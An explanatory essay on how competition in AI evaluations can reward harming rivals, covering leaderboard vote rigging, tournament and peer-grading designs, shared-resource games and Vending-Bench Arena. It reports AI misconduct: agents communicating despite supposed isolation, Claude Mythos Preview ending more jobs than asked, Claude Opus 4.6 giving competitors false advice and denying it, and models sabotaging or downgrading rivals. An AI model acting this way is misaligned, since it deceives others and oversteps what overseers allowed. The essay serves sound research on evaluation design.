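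The criticism largely stands despite the overlapping margins, since a developer who publishes only its best score exploits this kind of luck. How much it gains is less clear. Singh and colleagues give two figures for their simulation that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It promised that scores following heavy private testing would be marked as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

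A lucky score can move a model above a competitor on the leaderboard without taking away any of the competitor's votes. But models also compete for a limited supply of visitors. Each battle includes only two models, so a developer with many versions on the website leaves fewer battles for everyone else. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (those whose internal numbers anyone can download) received 29.7 per cent between them.

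Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that open models account for 40.9 per cent. The gap between this figure and Singh and colleagues' is smaller than it seems, because they count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent. Adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6 per cent.

Training on data from Arena seems to help developers do better on questions like Arena's. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, and used another model to judge the answers.

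| Share of training material from Arena | Battles won against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena reasonably objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. Still, a developer who gets more of this data probably gains something that a developer with less of it misses.

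Competitors can also affect one another through Arena's rules for retiring models. According to Singh and colleagues, Arena could stop showing a model after 3,000 votes if more than three providers offered better ones at the same price or less. A retired model collects no new votes, and its old votes may become a poor guide to its performance as visitors start asking about different things. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Any one developer has little power to harm a rival this way, since it takes several providers to push a model out.

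### Rigging the vote

An outsider can harm a model more directly by voting against it. The order at the top may depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003 per cent of a set of Arena data, put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both battles, that version had lost to a much weaker model, and neither battle involved the version it overtook.

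In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes. An attacker has to recognise which model wrote an answer, and simple software could do this with over 95 per cent accuracy. Pushing the top model down to second place took 557 votes, and raising the second model to first took 696. Of the eight possible one-place moves within the top five, six took fewer than 1,000 votes, but one took more than 3,000. The attacker also has to wait for the target model to appear, so casting the 557 votes against the top model required about 35,000 prompts.

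Huang and colleagues argue that a developer can promote its own model much more easily than it can demote a rival, because it can recognise its own model's answers more reliably, for instance by keeping a log of everything the model writes. Demoting a rival also helps bystanders. If the third-placed developer demotes the leader, for example, the second-placed model may take first place. A developer willing to cheat would therefore usually do better to promote its own model than to demote a rival.

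In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) note that a given model takes part in only about 1 per cent of battles, but that attackers can also change its rank by voting in the other 99 per cent. If an attacker wants to promote model A, a dishonest vote for C against B lowers B's score relative to A's, which may let A overtake B. In their simulations, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about four places on average when the attacker used only that model's battles, and by about ten when the attacker used every battle.

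Fleisig and colleagues compared several kinds of manipulation on a smaller set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They allowed up to 10,000 extra or altered votes and up to ten extra models.

| Manipulation | Who could do it | Largest rise | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting dishonestly | Visitors | 20 places | Verify voters and look for suspicious patterns |
| Asking questions that suit one model | Visitors | 15 places | Group similar questions and weight the groups equally |
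| Entering copies of other models | Developers | 15 places | Limit similar entries and give less weight to wins by weak models |
| Entering copies and choosing questions | Developers who also vote | 45 places | Combine the two defences above |

Entering copies works much like adding the two extra models in the earlier example. The developer looks for a model that usually beats the rival but loses to the developer's own, and each copy of that model lowers the rival's standing. Even honest entries can affect other models' places. Fleisig and colleagues compared the real ranking with one that left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Including it had moved six other models up by one to three places.

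Rising two or three places took less than 2 per cent of the votes. But the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total on the leaderboard, and Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million. All these attacks were simulated, and Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

The proposed defences make cheating harder but don't rule it out. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack on a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it to build the software that recognises the target. They recommend logins, limits on how often each account can vote, tests to screen out bots, and checks for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. Arena already had some of these protections and was adding others. Min and colleagues tried throwing out votes that contradicted the expected result, but the best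 attacks still gained six or seven places. When Fleisig and colleagues gave less weight to wins by weak models, the largest rise from entering copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly.

### Developers' acts and models' acts

In all these cases, a person or company does the manipulating, and the models only answer prompts. If a developer rigs votes for its model and wins customers as a result, the model spreads regardless of whether it is kind or spiteful. That success may encourage developers to rig more votes, but it doesn't select for spite in models, because the model did nothing to its rivals.

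An AI agent that can browse the web could, in principle, rig a leaderboard by casting votes itself, and training that rewarded a higher rank could reinforce this behaviour. Whether a model can harm its rivals therefore depends on what it can access during a test as well as on how the test is scored.

Developers can believe they are testing models separately when they aren't. In August 2026, Shivam reported in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack Hugging Face* that agents in OpenAI test runs had exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Developers therefore need to check what the runs share, such as storage, network connections and the software that marks the answers. They can also run a model alone and then alongside others. A change in its score larger than chance would explain would suggest that something connects the runs,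 but an unchanged score wouldn't prove them separate, because the agents might have a channel that none of them has yet used to affect a score.

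## Tournaments and peer grading, where rivals meet or judge each other

Programs that play each other in a tournament can often lower each other's scores, which models that take a test separately can't do. Researchers looking for good strategies in multiplayer games often invite people to submit programs and hold a *round robin*, in which every program plays every other. The best-known examples are two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

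Caspar Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation on 13 July 2026, identifies a problem with tournaments. Organisers usually reward the programs that finish at the top, so a program's opponents are also its rivals.

### When opponents are rivals

Suppose a tournament of four programs has one match left, between the two leaders, and the second-placed program can give up 5 points to take 100 from its opponent.

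| Program | Score if it does nothing | Score if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 200 |
| Second | 290 | 285 |
| Third | 250 | 250 |
| Fourth | 200 | 200 |

By giving up 5 points, the second program wins the tournament and raises its relative payoff by about 28 points (100/3 − 5). The third program moves up to second place without doing anything.

If the organisers instead paid entrants a dollar for every point, the attack would cost its author $5 and gain nothing. Oesterheld regards payment by points as the most principled scheme but thinks it impractical. The scheme would pay people merely for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling regulations. Also, much of the reward is prestige, which organisers can't hand out in proportion to points.

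His own example is a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which players occasionally get a chance to deduct 100 points from an opponent's score, without losing any points themselves and without the opponent noticing. An opponent that noticed could retaliate, and the player might then lose points too. A player rewarded for its total points has no reason to take this chance, but one rewarded for its rank always does, and would even give up a few points to get it.

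### Splitting the field

Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants at random into two groups, A and B. Every program in A plays every program in B, but programs in the same group don't play each other. The organisers then rank each group separately.

Suppose the second and fourth programs are in group A, the first and third are in group B, and, for simplicity, the scores come out as before. The second program can still give up 5 points to take 100 from the first, but it wins group A either way, with 285 points if it does and 290 if it doesn't. Only the third program gains, because it now wins group B. If the first and second programs are in the same group, they never meet, so neither can harm the other. In terms of the four conditions, a program can now harm only programs it isn't compared with.

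The split doesn't remove every reason for spite, since a program might still win points by threatening its opponents.

The split also makes each program's score a less reliable guide to its quality, because the program faces fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, a round robin gives each program 39 opponents. Oesterheld puts the number after the split at 19, although an even split would give 20. The loss of reliability matters most in small tournaments. These are also the tournaments that most need the split, because in a large field, harming one opponent rarely changes one's own place.

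The incentive to harm opponents also returns if outsiders merge the two rankings and the merged ranking brings prestige. Anyone who has the programs can run a full round robin and announce an overall winner. With only the scores, they can still compare the winners of the two groups. This comparison is unfair in a small tournament, because the winners faced different opponents, but it becomes reasonable in a large one, where both sets of opponents are large random samples of the same field.

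Organisers could try to prevent this by publishing each score only as a distance from the top of its group. But if both groups contain a program that always defects, readers can use its scores to line up the two scales. Publishing only the order of finish hides more, but readers can't see whether the runner-up almost won. Oesterheld worries that this would encourage gambling, because a close second place would earn less credit.

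Another weakness, inferred from the design and not part of his argument, is that one owner might have programs in both groups. The owner's program in B plays all the rivals of the one in A and could give up its own points to harm them. The program in A could do the same for the one in B. Organisers could prevent this by putting all of an owner's programs in the same group, provided they know who owns each program.

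### How often harm is cheap

Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, because they offer few chances to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself. The usual payoffs support this guess. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Tit for tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. A program that defects against it once and then cooperates again gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so it loses one point, as does tit for tat. Because the losses are equal, the attacker gains nothing relative to tit for tat, and in a larger field its payoff falls relative to the average of the other players.

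*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran that tournament from the surviving code. Tit for tat won again, and successful programs tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive. This fits Oesterheld's guess, though the rerun also found that the original set of entrants was especially favourable to tit for tat.

He expects more complex games to give programs more chances to harm rivals with little loss to themselves. A large field may not protect against spite if only two programs have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other.

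### Grading one's rivals

A program in a tournament can harm a rival only if the game provides a way, but a grader can always give a low mark. Suppose a dozen models answer the same questions and mark each other out of ten. A low mark directly reduces a rival's average and usually costs the grader nothing. When the cost *c* is zero, so is the threshold *c*(*N* − 1), and the grader gains in a field of any size. (Harm that costs nothing isn't quite a spiteful act, but it becomes one if the grader risks a penalty.)

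Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, tested peer grading with 12 models. The models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and marked all the answers, producing 55,440 marks, excluding those they gave themselves. On two other sets of questions with known answers, the average mark a model received correlated strongly with its accuracy (0.90 and 0.87). Peer grading can therefore be informative. But the researchers warn that excluding self-marking doesn't make it impartial, because a model's marks for its competitors still affect its own rank.

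A model can even benefit without singling out a rival. Suppose one of the twelve marks every answer a point lower than it otherwise would. Each rival's average comes from eleven graders, so it falls by 1/11 of a point. The harsh grader's own average doesn't change, because only the other models grade its answers.

Harsher graders tended to score higher in the experiment, although Margalit and colleagues caution against reading much into a pattern among twelve models. When they adjusted for each grader's severity, no model moved more than two places, so harshness made little difference to this ranking. The adjustment would correct for a grader's general severity but wouldn't undo a low mark aimed at one rival.

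### Partition methods

Academic conferences have long had this problem, because reviewers often have their own papers in the same competition. One solution resembles the split tournament. In *Sum of Us* (2009), Alon, Fischer and colleagues worked out how well it can perform.

In their model, each of *n* agents votes for any number of the others, and an organiser must choose *k* of the agents. Each agent cares only about being chosen. A selection method is *strategyproof* if an agent can't improve its own chance by misreporting its opinion of the others. Choosing the agents with the most votes isn't strategyproof, because an agent may get in by withholding a vote from a close competitor.

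No strategyproof method can guarantee a good choice unless it uses chance. Suppose Ann and Bob vote for each other, there is one place, and the method picks Ann. If Bob withdraws his vote, the method must still pick Ann, who now has no votes, over Bob, who has one. Otherwise Bob would gain by withdrawing his vote. Alon and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any number of places, even when all but one of the agents are selected.

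One solution is to divide the agents at random into two groups and fill about half the places from each group, using only the other group's votes. An agent's votes can then affect only who is selected from the other group, so the agent has nothing to gain by lying.

The drawback is that the chosen agents may not be the most popular. On average, they have at least a quarter as many votes as the best possible choice. Suppose, for example, that there is one place and only one agent has received a vote. A coin toss decides which group supplies the winner, so the agent's group has a one-in-two chance. The vote counts only if the voter is in the other group, which is also about a one-in-two chance, so the chance of both is about one in four. When there are many places, organisers can use more groups, and the loss shrinks towards zero.

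Conference papers are harder to divide into groups than single agents, because papers share authors and authors review several papers. Xu and Zhao (2018) extended the method to this case in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*. It works if the pattern of authorship meets a simple condition, and they found that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, met it. Dividing people up can keep the best-qualified reviewer away from a paper, a problem that *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (2022) examines.

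Partition methods are much weaker against teams. Alon and colleagues prove that if a method must also prevent any two agents from profiting by lying together, it can hardly do better than choosing at random. With 10 places for 100 agents, it can't guarantee more than about a tenth of the votes the best choice would have. A developer with one model in each group could exploit a partition method by having each model mark down the other's rivals. As in the split tournament, the developer's models should all be in the same group.

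Margalit and colleagues suggest partition methods as a next step if developers start training or prompting models to climb rankings based on peer grades. To judge how urgent that step is, we need to know how models grade each other now.

### Do AI judges favour themselves?

Researchers often use language models to judge other models' answers because human judges are slow and expensive. A model that rates its own answer best may be biased, or it may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that just comparing the marks a model gives itself with those it gives others doesn't separate bias from better answers.

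Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without their authors' names. If the other seven judges rank a model's answer fourth on average and the model itself ranks it third, its self-preference is one place.

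All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Here are five of them.

| Judge | Places by which it favoured its own answer | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first overall, so the last column doesn't show that it is the most biased judge. The two Qwen models look modest in that column only because their answers were weak. Doctors hadn't finished checking the answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether each model overrates its own work or the others underrate it.

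A model that favours its own answer in a ranking necessarily harms its rivals. If it moves its own answer up by 1.22 places, the other seven move down by about 0.17 places each on average. With separate marks out of ten, a model could overrate itself without lowering anyone else's mark, and organisers could discard the mark it gave itself. A model's judgement of itself is harder to discard in a scheme like the one in *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), where every model ranks the full set of anonymous answers, including its own.

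Hiding the names doesn't remove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank the answers to 200 of the questions both with and without names. Self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as a familiar style or way of reasoning.

If so, self-preference should disappear when style is removed, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that it did. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, without writing anything, and repeated this 30 times. They then gave each of the 300 selections a score out of seven without knowing who had made it. Some models scored their own selections higher and others scored them lower. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own more than a point higher than the rest,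 but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was close to zero.

These results don't settle how much self-preference is a mistake. According to Chae and colleagues, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes almost 90 per cent of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty assessing hard questions. Even if most self-preference is a mistake of this kind, it would still distort a ranking, and selection based on that ranking could reward it.

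### Do they mark down known rivals?

Judges do treat work differently when told that another model produced it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one of its own and one by another model. They labelled each selection sometimes as the judge's own and sometimes as the work of "another language model", whether or not the label was true. The judges gave selections labelled as their own 0.43 points more on average. The actual source of the selection had no detectable effect.

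Eight of the ten judges gave lower marks to selections labelled as another model's than they had given earlier without labels. GPT-5.5 lowered its marks for these selections by about a third of a point and barely changed its marks for those labelled as its own. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its marks for selections labelled as its own and barely changed the others.

This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where showing names slightly reduced self-preference. One possible explanation is that the label "this is your own" explicitly identifies the model's work, while a model shown a list of product names may not connect one of them with itself. Model size may matter too, as *UDA* (2025) reports that showing real names reduces self-preference in large models and increases it in smaller ones. Organisers should probably hide names anyway, but they shouldn't expect this to make the judges impartial.

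None of this is strategic downgrading, because the judges in these experiments had nothing to gain from giving a low mark, and the label "another language model" doesn't identify a competitor. A strategic grader would mark down the rivals closest to it in the ranking and would stop if its marks no longer affected its own place, while a biased grader would continue.

Older evidence suggests that models usually grade each other generously. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that most marks were between 0.9 and the maximum of 1. Competition may change this, as in *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), where agents competed in a debate and then judged each other's proposals. The researchers found signs of strategic voting, including harsh reviews that seemed intended to protect the reviewer, and this voting increased over successive rounds. But they relied on another model to identify it, and the group's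 decisions still depended mainly on the quality of the answers.

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested strategic downgrading more directly. They simulated a conference in which 50 language-model agents wrote papers and reviewed each other's for ten rounds. The instructions explained the rules and payoffs and gave reviewers an explicit option to sabotage a rival's paper by scoring it two steps too low. In some versions, ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five. Ring members aimed to get as many of their ring's papers accepted as possible, and could also give each other's papers top marks.

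A lone reviewer gains little from sabotage relative to the risk. If the sabotage gets a paper rejected that would have been accepted, its place goes to another rejected paper, which the saboteur can't choose. Suppose 200 rejected papers are equally likely to get the place and the reviewer wrote two of them. The reviewer then has a 1 per cent chance of benefiting. In a ring of five reviewers who each wrote two of the papers, the chance that one of them benefits is 5 per cent, while the saboteur's risk of being audited is the same.

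The table shows how often reviewers took the option when everyone could submit the same number of papers.

| Reviewers | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a ring | 12% | 13% |
| In a ring, counting the whole ring's acceptances | 75% | 30% |
| In a ring, told to count only their own | 39% | 26% |

Ring members have more reason to sabotage outsiders when they count the whole ring's acceptances. But they still sabotaged outsiders more often than other reviewers did when told to count only their own papers, which removed that extra reason. Simple programs that calculated the best choice showed no such difference. Li and colleagues connect the ring members' behaviour to earlier findings that language models favour their own group.

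The language models responded much less than the calculating programs to an increase in the reward for sabotage. In another version, an author's past average score determined how many papers it could submit later, so a low mark did lasting damage to a rival. In the larger simulations with calculating programs, this rule raised the rate of sabotage from 10 to 61 per cent. Among language-model reviewers outside rings, the rate rose from 12 to 20 per cent for DeepSeek and fell from 13 to 11 per cent for Qwen.

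It is hard to say how much of the sabotage outside rings was strategic, since a model given a menu of options may sometimes pick one for no good reason. The researchers didn't retrain the models on the results, so these rates reflect tendencies the models had before any selection on peer grades.

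## Agents that harvest the same resource

Agents that share a resource can harm each other without meaning to. A fishing boat reduces its neighbours' catch just by fishing, whereas a reviewer has to give a low mark to harm a rival. In many such settings, one agent can also attack another directly. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, published a game that shows how agents can learn when an attack is worthwhile.

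### The Gathering game

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two agents collect apples from a patch in a small grid world. An agent earns one point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. A hit gives neither agent any points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

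The agents were tiny neural networks that learned by trial and error, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. They trained for 40 million steps, in games of 1,000 steps. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed an agent, and measured how often the agents fired while both were in the game.

Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the rate of firing were almost always increases. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even the agents that gave the most weight to future rewards didn't learn to fire.

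*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents with larger networks fired at opponents more often at every level of scarcity. This is probably because hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less. Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim.

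### When firing is selfish and when it is spiteful

Suppose chasing and aiming at another agent take as long as picking one apple, and an agent that is shot and removed misses five apples. If apples are scarce, the shooter can pick those five itself. If apples are plentiful, the shooter was already picking as fast as it could, so it gains nothing from the other agent's absence.

| Apples | Shooter's payoff | Other agent's payoff | Shooter's relative payoff, with two agents |
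|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | +4 (5 gained, 1 lost) | −5 | +9 |
| Plentiful | −1 | −5 | +4 |

Firing when apples are scarce is selfish harm, because the shooter ends up with more apples than if it had not fired. Firing when they are plentiful is spiteful, and could be rewarded only if the agents were scored relative to each other. In Gathering, each agent was rewarded for its own apples, which explains why firing declined as apples became plentiful.

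If a developer instead kept whichever agent collected more, firing would help an agent get selected in both cases. If the developer compared each agent with the average of a larger group, firing when apples are plentiful would help only in groups of five or fewer, because the harm of 5 must exceed the number of rivals. Leibo and colleagues didn't select agents in this way, so their results are evidence that agents learn to harm each other for gain, but not that they learn spite.

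A developer could test for spite by moving trained agents to a world full of apples and seeing whether they still fire. But some might fire only out of a habit learned when apples were scarce.

### Depletion and interference

Agents in a shared environment can affect each other's payoffs in two ways. They can deplete a resource that others need, which harms the others as a by-product, or they can interfere directly, such as by firing the beam in Gathering. Depletion is mild in Gathering because every apple grows back.

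*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of the game in which apples grow back only near other apples. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10 per cent chance of growing one at each step. With one or two nearby, the chance is 1 per cent, and with none it is zero. If the agents pick a patch bare, it stays bare until the game ends. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

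Groups of twelve agents went through three phases as they trained. They quickly learned not to fire, because apples were plentiful and firing brought no benefit. After about 900 games, they had become so good at picking that they stripped the map about halfway through each game, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about 1,500 games on, they learned to fire at each other, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful.

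The total harvest then recovered to slightly above its original level, because agents removed by the beam couldn't pick apples and the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam to prevent direct attacks, depletion got worse, and the agents often used up the apples before the end of the game.

The firing still looks selfish, because after 3,000 games an agent collected more by firing than by not firing, however many of the others fired. In a separate experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent drove the others out of one area, harvested there without exhausting the apples, and collected more than they did.

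### Using depletion as a weapon

An agent can also act spitefully by depleting a shared resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of GovSim, a set of games in which language models share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. The shared resource holds up to 100 units. In each of twelve rounds, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to that limit. If the resource falls below 5 units, it collapses. This version omits the original game's discussion period, so agents can affect each other only through how much they take.

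Suppose five agents share a pool of 100 units and each takes 10 per round. The remaining 50 double to 100, and after twelve rounds each agent has 120. If one agent instead takes 60 in the first round while the others take 10 each, the pool is emptied, leaving the greedy agent with 60 units and the others with 10 each. The greedy agent ends up with 60 fewer units than in the first case, but each of the others has 110 fewer, so the greedy agent's relative payoff is 50 instead of zero.

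Emptying the shared pool harms every rival at once, so it can be advantageous in a group of any size, unlike firing the beam at a single rival.

### Language models sharing a stock

Researchers still use games like Gathering to test learning agents, and *SocialJax* (2025) collects several of them. Much of the recent work uses language models instead. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups in the original GovSim experiments (Piatti et al., 2024) failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term consequences of what they took.

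An agent that ruins a fishery by mistake lowers its own payoff and everyone else's. This is spiteful by the definition used here, although the cause is poor foresight rather than malice. Selection could still reward it. If a developer kept the agent with the largest catch in each group, the agent that took 60 units would win, whatever its reason for taking them. If the developer compared groups' total catches instead, that agent's group would lose to one that had shown restraint.

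One agent may be enough to ruin a resource that the others would have preserved. *Social Priors* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-32B, a language model, to be prosocial or antisocial, and tested them in a simulated fishery. Groups made up only of the original model kept the fishery going for the full twelve months, but groups of four original models and one antisocial agent never did. In its private plans, the antisocial agent prepared excuses for its catch in advance. Its behaviour was spiteful if it caught less in total than it would have by holding back, and otherwise selfish.

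A game can also describe a resource as shared when one agent's harvest doesn't affect the others' payoffs. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports this problem in its own simulation. The program granted every request in full, even when requests exceeded the available stock, and partly refilled the stock after agents had emptied it. The size of the stock didn't affect anyone's payoff. The most restrained agents went bankrupt, and their restraint helped nobody. A researcher can catch this problem by making one agent take much more than usual and checking whether the others' payoffs change.

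### Sabotage and attacks

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave agents an option that was almost purely spiteful. Five small language models spent energy on every word they generated and earned it by answering exam questions, called jobs. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working unless another agent donated some. In one version, an agent could spend 10 energy to spoil a job, so that no agent who attempted it that day would earn anything.

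Across all the runs, the agents chose sabotage only four times. Qwen3-8B made all four choices, when it was told to maximise its own energy. No agent chose sabotage when told to maximise the group's total.

Sabotage used 10 energy and the agent's only action for the day, so the agent also gave up its chance to do a job. If that chance was worth 90, the agent lost 100 in total. In a group of five, sabotage would then improve its standing against the average only if it made one rival lose more than 400. Jobs were worth between 200 and 800, and the saboteur also had to guess which one a capable rival would choose. Nobody ranked the agents or retrained them on the results, so the experiment mainly shows how rarely these models choose spite without a reward for it.

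Agents could also harm each other through advice. They recommended jobs to one another each day, and agents that succeeded at the same job split the reward. When told to maximise their own energy, they more often steered several others towards one job while choosing a different one. This may have been poor coordination, but an agent gives up less by harming a rival this way than by sabotage.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food, and an attack eliminated the other agent and took its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials either way. Neither of the two Claude models attacked, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually shared its energy.

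These models are now old, and every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each. The attacks were also selfish, since the attacker gained the victim's energy. If an attack had destroyed that energy instead, continued attacks would have been better evidence of spite.

### Shared computers

Outside simulations, AI agents already share computing capacity, request limits and files. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agents draw on a daily pool of credits for calling a model. Each agent has a reason to spend freely, and together they may exhaust the pool.

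A similar problem has occurred with network connections. *HiveMind* (2026) describes eleven agents that shared one account key and one connection to Anthropic's models. Three failed with connection errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The paper attributes the failures to poor coordination rather than a lack of capacity.

Agents on one machine also compete for resources such as memory. *ToolSched* (2026) points out that an agent usually doesn't know about the others on its machine. When a command fails because the others have used up a resource, the agent may keep retrying, which makes the shortage worse for everyone.

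Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had a similar problem with a shared file. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes experiments in which Cursor ran hundreds of coding agents on a single project. In an early design, agents claimed tasks in one file and locked it while they made changes. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor later said that the agents didn't understand why holding a lock mattered.

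In one case of direct interference, a user asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down others as well, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic, the model's developer, counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions.

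None of these cases involved an agent trying to harm a rival. Cursor's agents were working on the same project, and nothing suggests that the jobs Mythos shut down belonged to competitors. So far, the evidence of agents deliberately attacking each other over a resource comes from simulations. This may be partly because such systems are new. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues still described groups of advanced agents as rare and often tightly controlled.

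### Closing one channel and leaving the other open

A designer can block depletion or interference separately.

| Change | In the apple game | On shared computers | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent interference | Disable the beam | Stop agents from ending each other's jobs | Using up what others need |
| Prevent depletion | Give each agent its own orchard | Reserve capacity for each agent | Attacking others directly |

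If each agent had its own orchard, neither would have a selfish reason to fire, because the shooter could no longer collect the other agent's apples. Firing would still reduce the other agent's harvest, so the agents would still have a spiteful reason to fire if a developer ranked them against each other.

Companies already sell computing capacity in ways that limit depletion. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes between dedicated services, which give a customer its own processors; reserved services, which guarantee a certain speed; and standard services, whose speed depends on how busy the system is. On a standard service, an agent could try to slow a rival by sending useless requests, but it would have to pay for them, and most of the harm would fall on customers it has no reason to hurt.

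The attack makes more sense on a small machine where a developer is testing two models under a time limit and will keep the one that finishes more tasks. If one model gives up the time for one task to fill the memory, and this stops the other from finishing three, the first gains a net two tasks on the second. Reserving memory and processing time for each model would prevent this, provided neither can stop the other's programs or change its files.

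## AI vendors competing for the same customers

Customers are a shared resource too. When two vending machines are on the same street, a sale for one is often a lost sale for the other. But vendors can affect each other in more ways than fishing boats can, because they also set prices, buy stock and write to each other.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulated vending business in which a model either works alone or competes with other models at the same location.

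### One machine, then several

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model gets $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine from storage and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

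In Vending-Bench Arena, each model runs its own vending machine at a shared location. The models can email each other, trade and send money, and Andon scores each on its own balance. In a July 2026 round, the models knew that their competitors were AI systems but saw only human names for them, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. A model therefore couldn't easily spare copies of itself or single out a particular company's model.

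The solo version has no other vendors to harm. In the Arena, a model can try to affect a competitor's balance in at least five ways:

- It can charge less. Arena customers "almost always pick the cheapest options", according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a difference of one cent can decide who makes the sale.
- It can give false advice. In an early 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports.
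- It can supply competitors on conditions. TechFeed describes how Claude Opus 5 became a wholesaler and offered bulk discounts to vendors who followed its retail prices.
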